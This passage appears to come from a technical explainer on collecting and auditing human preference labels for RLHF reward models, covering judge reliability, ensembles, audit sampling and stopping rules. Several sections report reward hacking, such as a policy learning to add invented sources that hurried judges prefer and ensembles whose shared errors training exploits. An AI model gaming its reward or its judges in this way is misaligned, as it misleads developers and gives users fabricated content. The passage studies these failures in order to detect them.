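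Some of that disagreement isn't error, since variation among human labels need not be noise to remove (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). If the goal is to estimate what share of a group prefers a response, one person's answer is a poor guide even when it is sincere. Suppose the share is 70%. A single answer, counted as 0 or 1, has an expected squared error of 0.21, and the average of k answers has an error of 0.21/k. An AI estimate that is always wrong by 25 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0625, which is better than the average of three people's answers (0.07) but worse than the average of four (0.0525). In experiments, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found one AI estimate comparable to three to five human labels. Asking the same AI model again helped only modestly, because it gave nearly the same answer each time.

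### The pairs on which people are slow and unreliable

Rules for choosing pairs often favour uncertain comparisons, which may be the ones people judge worst. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person's choice between two responses with log-odds of

η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in reward the person would see after full deliberation. β measures how much attention the person gives the comparison, and η is a bias towards one response for other reasons, such as its position or format. The usual Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1 and η to 0 for every pair.

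When judges have no bias toward either response, an even split between them can mean that Δ is close to zero and the responses are about equally good. It can also mean that Δ is large but the judges can't detect the difference (β is close to zero), for example because one of two fluent responses contains an error that takes twenty minutes to find. The labels look the same in both cases, so an ordinary reward model treats the responses as equally good either way.

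A label's information about Δ, the difference in quality between two responses, is at most β²/4, where β measures the judge's attention. By Xing's formula, identifying the better response with 95% reliability when Δ is 1 takes at least four labels if β is 1, and more than 300 if β is 0.1. If fatigue halves β, the judge must label about four times as many close pairs to provide the same information, so a break may be cheaper than another hour of labelling.

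Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is easy to see next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B first, even with unlimited labels, because B's easy win over C raises B's score.

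Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the pairwise results didn't fit any single set of scores, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The misfit is small, and differences between users or prompts could also have caused it.

A second dataset shows more directly that people judge close comparisons more slowly and less reliably, at least in one visual task. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The fitted curve implies that they were right about 76% of the time at the smallest difference and 97% at the largest. Their average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference.

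Similar effects are likely when people compare written answers. That would fit Gleave and Irving's finding that uncertain predictions tended to be for pairs people disagreed about. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, took between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair. Xing recommends recording response times, which in the bar experiment contained information about the size of the difference that was almost entirely missing from the labels.

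### When more labels teach the same mistake

The majority-vote calculation assumed that judges err independently. The result changes if their errors concentrate on certain pairs. Suppose judges are always right about half of the pairs but right only 40% of the time about the other half, because those pairs contain a misleading feature. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Judges per pair | Majority right, 70% accuracy on every pair | Majority right, misleading feature in half of pairs |
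|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 51% |

When a feature misleads the judges, every extra judge makes the majority less accurate. Shared errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, according to a standard formula in survey statistics. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than two.

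Training can amplify a human judge's mistake. Suppose 60% of hurried readers prefer an answer that cites an invented source, although they would reject it if they checked. With 100 labels, the developer can measure that 60% to within about ten percentage points. With 10,000, the margin is one point, and the reward model reliably adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the reward for an invented source. If 1% of the starting policy's answers contain an invented source, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1, full optimization multiplies the odds of one appearing by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. Invented sources then appear in 37% of answers.

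The earlier checks for overoptimization would miss this, because the policy is now exploiting the human judge rather than the reward model. The members of an ensemble would agree about the reward, and new human comparisons would confirm the reward model's predictions. The trust-region ratio would stay near 1, because the same kind of hurried reader decides the actual win rate.

Better judgements may be worth more than additional ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set gave almost no gain, while adding curated pairs steadily improved the reward model. The volume of uncurated labels didn't make up for their quality, though this result doesn't show that they shared a bias.

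### Can time, money or AI assistance help?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple forms of help let people judge an AI system that knows more than they do. The title refers to the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers gave participants a reason to trust the AI by telling them it was correct most of the time, but not always.

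In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone and then discussed it with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

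| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the discussion | 55% |
| Participants after it, no prepared arguments | 69% |
| Participants after it, arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The discussion helped people, but accepting the model's answer would have worked better. The prepared arguments produced no significant overall gain, but they did make participants more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when a judge is most needed. The researchers had not planned that comparison. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

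Participants gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had simply switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants had found contradictions or pieced together the answer through several questions. They would have fewer contradictions to find in a model that is consistently wrong.

The second study offered internet access, more time and better pay. It recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, again correct 75% of the time, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

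Participants given a list of suggested research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. In the first wave, the list was associated with significantly worse results. In the second, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer, it made no significant difference. Experts considered only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help, so better questions might have helped.

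The freelancers did about 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question, and ended up no more accurate than the AI they were checking. The research also raised their confidence in the AI's wrong answers, though by less than in its correct ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any claim in the AI's answer as support for its conclusion.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answer, and 73% of their answers were correct. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that hiding the answer helps, but the scores suggest that a developer could gain a lot by identifying the best judges.

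Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people assisted by a language model had outperformed both the model alone and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The overall gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. That advantage shrinks as fewer questions remain that people can answer and models can't.

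### When experts can only rule answers out

Experts can reduce errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, which multiplies the reward difference as Xing's β does. On a close pair, an annotator with twice the reliability provides about four times the information, so it can be worth paying up to four times as much per label. Because a person may be reliable on medicine but not on law, some methods choose the pair and the annotator together.

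The best mixture of weak labels and high-quality expert labels depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned models on five classification tasks, with high-quality labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above that. The thresholds depend on the assumed prices, but the pattern suggests that a large labelling programme should favour quality.

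Some questions are too broad for any single expert. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use experts who can judge only whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist may know that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is. The method assigns one expert to each of a question's K possible answers, picks an expert at random and asks whether their assigned answer is correct. The expert's reply either confirms that answer or rules it out.

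These rejections are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. If the system avoids the rejected answer on a share q of those questions, its estimated accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 95%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. When the system is wrong, which is 15% of the time, it has chosen one of three wrong answers. The expert happens to reject that answer in a third of those cases, or 5% of the total.

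A rejection is less informative than a correct answer. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n(1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 80%, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. In a test on medical abstracts, estimates from correct answers and from rejections were close, at 70.4% and 68.8%. On a small set of financial reports with 16 industries, they were 19.4% and 10.8%, and the estimate from rejections had a standard error of about 16 points. Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide an automated search for better ways of combining language-model calls, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

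The experiments derived all the rejections from known answers, so they didn't test whether real experts reject answers reliably. The protocol also assumes that an expert can confirm the correct answer when it falls in their field. If experts can do this, a developer could learn more from each question by asking the expert whose field covers the AI's answer. But those labels would be harder to reuse for testing other systems, and an expert who knew why they had been asked might be inclined to agree with the AI.

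The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a comparison between two long responses doesn't provide. Yin and colleagues suggest dividing some open-ended problems into parts. When a large software service fails, for example, each team of engineers can check whether its own component is at fault, even if nobody understands the whole system.

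## Checking the reward model and deciding when to stop labelling

A developer who uses every human judgement to train the reward model can't tell how wrong the model still is. An *audit sample* is a set of human labels on randomly chosen outputs that the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure the reward model's error.

Labels chosen for training can't reliably measure the reward model's accuracy. The earlier reward model got 1,200 of 10,000 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 88%. Of those errors, 800 were among the 2,000 low-confidence pairs and 400 were among the other 8,000. If people label only the low-confidence pairs, the model's accuracy on those labels is 60%, and after the developer trains on them it could be close to 100%. Both figures are misleading, and neither reflects the 400 confident errors. A random sample of 400 pairs would contain about 48 errors, including about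 16 confident ones.

Xu, Lu and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy tended to fall as its uncertainty rose. Uncertainty therefore helps to locate where errors are common, but it doesn't show how many errors remain among the model's confident judgements.

### Why other models are not an independent check

Checking a reward model against other models would be much cheaper than checking it against people. But if the models make the same mistakes, five of them could all give a high score to a bad answer.

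In an encouraging early experiment, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels from a gold reward model (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). The models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their training data. The researchers then optimized against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method overoptimized in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The plain average did overoptimize with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods still needed a KL penalty, but it could be a twentieth as strong as the one a single reward model needed.

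Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human labels. To vary the ensemble's members, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built reward models on each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed much more about the responses that optimization produced. Ensembles with varied pretraining worked best. On summaries, judged by a bigger reward model, the responses chosen by the largest such ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

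The ensemble members still shared errors, and training exploited them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about close cases but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

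Keeping one reward model back for measurement has a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues split their human labels in two and trained a reward model on each half, one to train the policy and the other to measure the results. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both models came from the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate how much the policy exploited the first one. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble missed part of a decline that showed up when the responses were compared by a separate language model that had never seen those preferences.

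Some shared errors probably predate the human labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in their values, even after controlling for the source and quantity of preference data.

Using judges from different companies helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts. Each question had been labelled by 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, according to the formula for panels with correlated errors. They were unanimous on 319 questions and contradicted the majority of people on 29 of those, which would almost never have happened if their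 errors were independent. The exact figures may not apply to reward models, because these were general models prompted to judge and a third of the questions came from those people disagreed about most.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge shares. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 points. The answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5, with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

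Low disagreement can accompany larger errors. Suppose each of five judges makes an error that is the sum of a shared part with variance C and an independent individual part with variance U. The error of their average then has variance C + U/5, while their expected disagreement is 4U/5.

| Shared variance, C | Individual variance, U | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
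| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The judges in the bottom row disagree a tenth as much, but the error variance of their average is five times as large.

Ensembles are still useful. On 120 mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that selecting answers by the average of five judges gave a correct answer about three percentage points more often than using a single judge. Disagreement can also help set priorities for human review. In *Wrong Together* (2026), which studies models that simulate human users, disagreement predicted well which estimated differences were wrong. But about half of the cases not sent to people remained unresolved, no matter how many of the most disputed ones were sent. *Judging the Judges* (2026) recommends auditing policies separately even after training them with an ensemble of judges.

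### Running an audit

An audit can use a blind comparison between two policies, as in the trust-region ratio test, on random prompts like those the policy will face in use. Results are easier to track if every audited policy is compared with the same reference, such as the starting policy. The developer subtracts the human win rate from the win rate the reward model predicts for the same pairs, then repeats the audit with fresh prompts during optimization to see how the gap changes. Audit comparisons added to the training data can't be reused in later audits.

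Suppose four audits of 400 comparisons each give these results:

| KL from the starting policy | Predicted win rate | Human win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 10 nats | 68% | 63% | 5 points |
| 20 nats | 75% | 64% | 11 points |
| 40 nats | 82% | 61% | 21 points |

The human win rates alone don't show whether the last policy is worse than the third. Each has a margin of error of about five points, and the difference between them has a margin of about seven. But the gap grew from 11 to 21 points, which is too much to explain by chance, so the developer has good reason to stop and investigate. People could also compare the last two policies directly, which would give a margin of five points instead of seven for the same 400 comparisons.

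These margins come from the usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p estimated from n comparisons, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is 50%:

| Comparisons | Margin of error | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 3 hours |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 13 hours |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points | 53 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 333 hours |

In the example at the start, people judged 5,000 of 200,000 responses. An audit of 400 comparisons would take 8% of the time they spent on that. The audit's margin of error would be almost the same if the policy had written 200 million responses, because it depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size.

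Serious failures need a different calculation, because the developer hopes to find none. If 1% of outputs were failures, a random sample of 300 would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing none. If an audit of 300 random outputs finds no failures, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For n outputs with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs, or 100 hours at two minutes each, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 1,000 hours. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

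### What an audit can't rule out

A failure rate of 1% is high for a widely used system, since it means 10,000 failures in every million responses. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 outputs, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 won't include it. If it occurs only on a kind of prompt that isn't in the audit, a larger sample won't include it either.

A good average can hide a bad result on one topic. If 400 comparisons cover 20 topics equally, each topic gets 20, and its win rate has a margin of error of 22 points. An audit also reflects the judges' biases.

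Choosing among audited policies introduces the same selection effect as choosing among responses. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and the developer audits each with 400 comparisons. The highest measured win rate will average almost 64%. Estimating the chosen checkpoint's win rate from a fresh sample removes this bias.

A random audit also does not limit how wrong the reward model could be about the best of many responses. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee for that case and tried it on mathematics problems with known answers. With 80 pairs, the guarantee was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

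Some changes in a model's outputs are easier to find by counting than by judging. The rise in lists from 8% to 50% would be obvious in a few hundred outputs, even if every judge preferred the ones with lists. Tracking length, format and repeated phrases doesn't require human judges, though the developer has to think of the right things to count.

### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

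An audit can also use the reward model's predictions for outputs that nobody has judged. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of N predictions with a small set of n human labels. If f is the model's prediction and Y the human answer, the estimate is

(average of f over the N unlabelled cases) − (average of f − Y over the n labelled cases).

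The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second measures the bias and removes it. The cost-saving rule for combining AI and human ratings in an earlier section uses the same kind of correction. The 95% margin is

1.96√(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

Suppose the reward model predicts an average win rate of 70% for the new response on 20,000 unlabelled pairs. On 400 audited pairs, it predicts 71%, but people prefer the new response in only 63%. The model overestimates the win rate by eight points on the audited pairs, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. If the model's prediction f has a standard deviation of 0.30, and its difference from the human label, f − Y, has one of 0.38, the 95% margin of error is 3.7 points. The 400 labels alone would give a margin of 4.7 points, and matching the combined estimate would take about 640 labels.

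The reward model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but it must not have been trained on the audit labels. Otherwise its errors on them would be unusually small and the correction would be too weak. The labelled and unlabelled pairs must also come from the same distribution, so a correction measured on last week's policy may be wrong for this week's. If the developer doesn't have enough labels to separate into training and audit sets, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to use the same labels for both, by correcting each prediction model with labels it wasn't trained on.

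Poor predictions can make the margin of error wider than it would be with the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight estimated from the data. If the weight is zero, the estimate uses only the labels.

With the best weight and many unlabelled cases, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between predictions and human answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives this for comparing two systems, where the correlation is between the predicted and human differences in their scores. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, 0.6 saves 36%, and 0.9 saves 81%. The saving will probably shrink as a policy overoptimizes, because the reward model's scores then predict human preferences less well. A developer who planned for a 36% saving would then need to buy more labels.

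### Dividing an audit among tasks

A policy has many uses, and the reward model may be reliable on some and not on others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, work out how to divide human labels among tasks when the aim is to estimate an average for each. For a task with importance w, cost per label c, and variance A left over after the best use of the AI prediction, the ideal number of labels is proportional to

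√(wA/c).

If medical questions have four times the leftover variance of coding questions, they should get twice as many labels. If each medical label also costs four times as much, both kinds of question should get the same number.

Nobody knows A in advance, so the method estimates it while collecting labels. It starts with three labels per task, then repeatedly buys a label for the task with the greatest estimated reduction in error per unit of cost, with a bonus for tasks whose A is still uncertain. In simulations with 100 tasks, this matched the accuracy of dividing labels equally among tasks, with up to 22.7% fewer labels.

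On a real survey with 68 questions, where a language model predicted each respondent's answers, the saving was at most 4.5%. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, dividing the labels equally among the questions was more accurate. Ye and colleagues trace the problem mainly to yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers happen to agree, the estimated variance drops, and the method assigns fewer labels to that question while its estimate is still wrong.

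This could be a serious problem in a safety audit. If 5% of a task's outputs are failures, there is an 86% chance that the first three labels will show none, and the task would then look easy. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum number of labels for every task where a failure would be harmful, and using the adaptive method only for the rest.

Like the earlier formulas for mixing cheap and costly judges, the method optimizes estimation, not training, so the 22.7% and 4.5% figures don't predict savings in RLHF.

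### When to stop

In principle, a developer should buy another label only if its expected value is greater than its cost. Ye and colleagues assume a fixed budget, but their formula also implies a stopping point for audits. One more label on a task reduces its weighted squared error by about wA/n², which falls below the cost c when

n = √(wA/c).

If a comparison costs $2 and A is 0.25, then 400 comparisons is the right number when avoiding an error of five percentage points is worth about $3,200. If avoiding that error were worth four times as much, the right number would be 800.

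A label has no value if it can't change a decision. Suppose the only question is whether to adopt a new policy. If people preferred it in 240 of 400 comparisons, it would have to lose more than 90 of the next 100 to fall behind, so there is little reason to continue labelling. If they preferred it in 204, the next 100 could easily reverse the result, but the two policies are then probably so close in quality that the choice hardly matters.

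The audited gains from previous rounds give a rough idea of what the next round of training labels is worth. Suppose each round uses 5,000 labels, and people preferred the new policy to the previous one 60%, 56% and 53% of the time. The next round might reach 52%. At two minutes per label, the labelling would take 167 hours, and distinguishing 52% from 50% would take another 80 hours of comparisons. Another round is hard to justify when its gain would be too small to measure in a reasonable amount of time.

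The end of the gains in one round is a reason to stop optimizing against the current reward model, not necessarily to stop labelling. The gap between predicted and human win rates helps to tell these apart:

| Human win rate | Gap | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Small | Continue optimizing |
| Still rising | Growing | Collect training labels on the current policy's responses soon |
| Flat or falling | Large | Return to the best audited policy, label its responses and retrain the reward model |
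| Flat | Small | Stop buying training labels, unless the policy is still changing |

The exception in the last row matters because a policy can keep changing while its win rate stays the same. New prompts, further training or a weaker KL penalty can lead it to produce responses that no audit has covered. A developer should keep auditing as long as the policy is changing, and resume collecting training labels if the gap widens. Flat gains also don't prove that the reward model is right, since Wolf and colleagues still found overoptimization after four rounds.

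These rules have had uneven testing on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and later Rafailov and colleagues, showed that a policy's quality often peaks during optimization, which is the reason to stop when the audited gain ends. But they located the peak with automated judges, which are practical to run on every checkpoint. Their experiments don't show how reliably a few hundred human comparisons at a time would find it. Wolf and colleagues ran a fixed four rounds, so they measured diminishing returns but didn't test a stopping rule.

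Researchers have mostly tried comparing a label's value with its cost on simpler problems. Krueger and colleagues tested this on small reinforcement-learning tasks. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues used a related calculation to evaluate language models rather than train them. The rule closest to everyday practice is the 65% limit on predicted win rate that Nie and colleagues adopted at Meta, but it determines how far to optimize within a round, not how many rounds to run.
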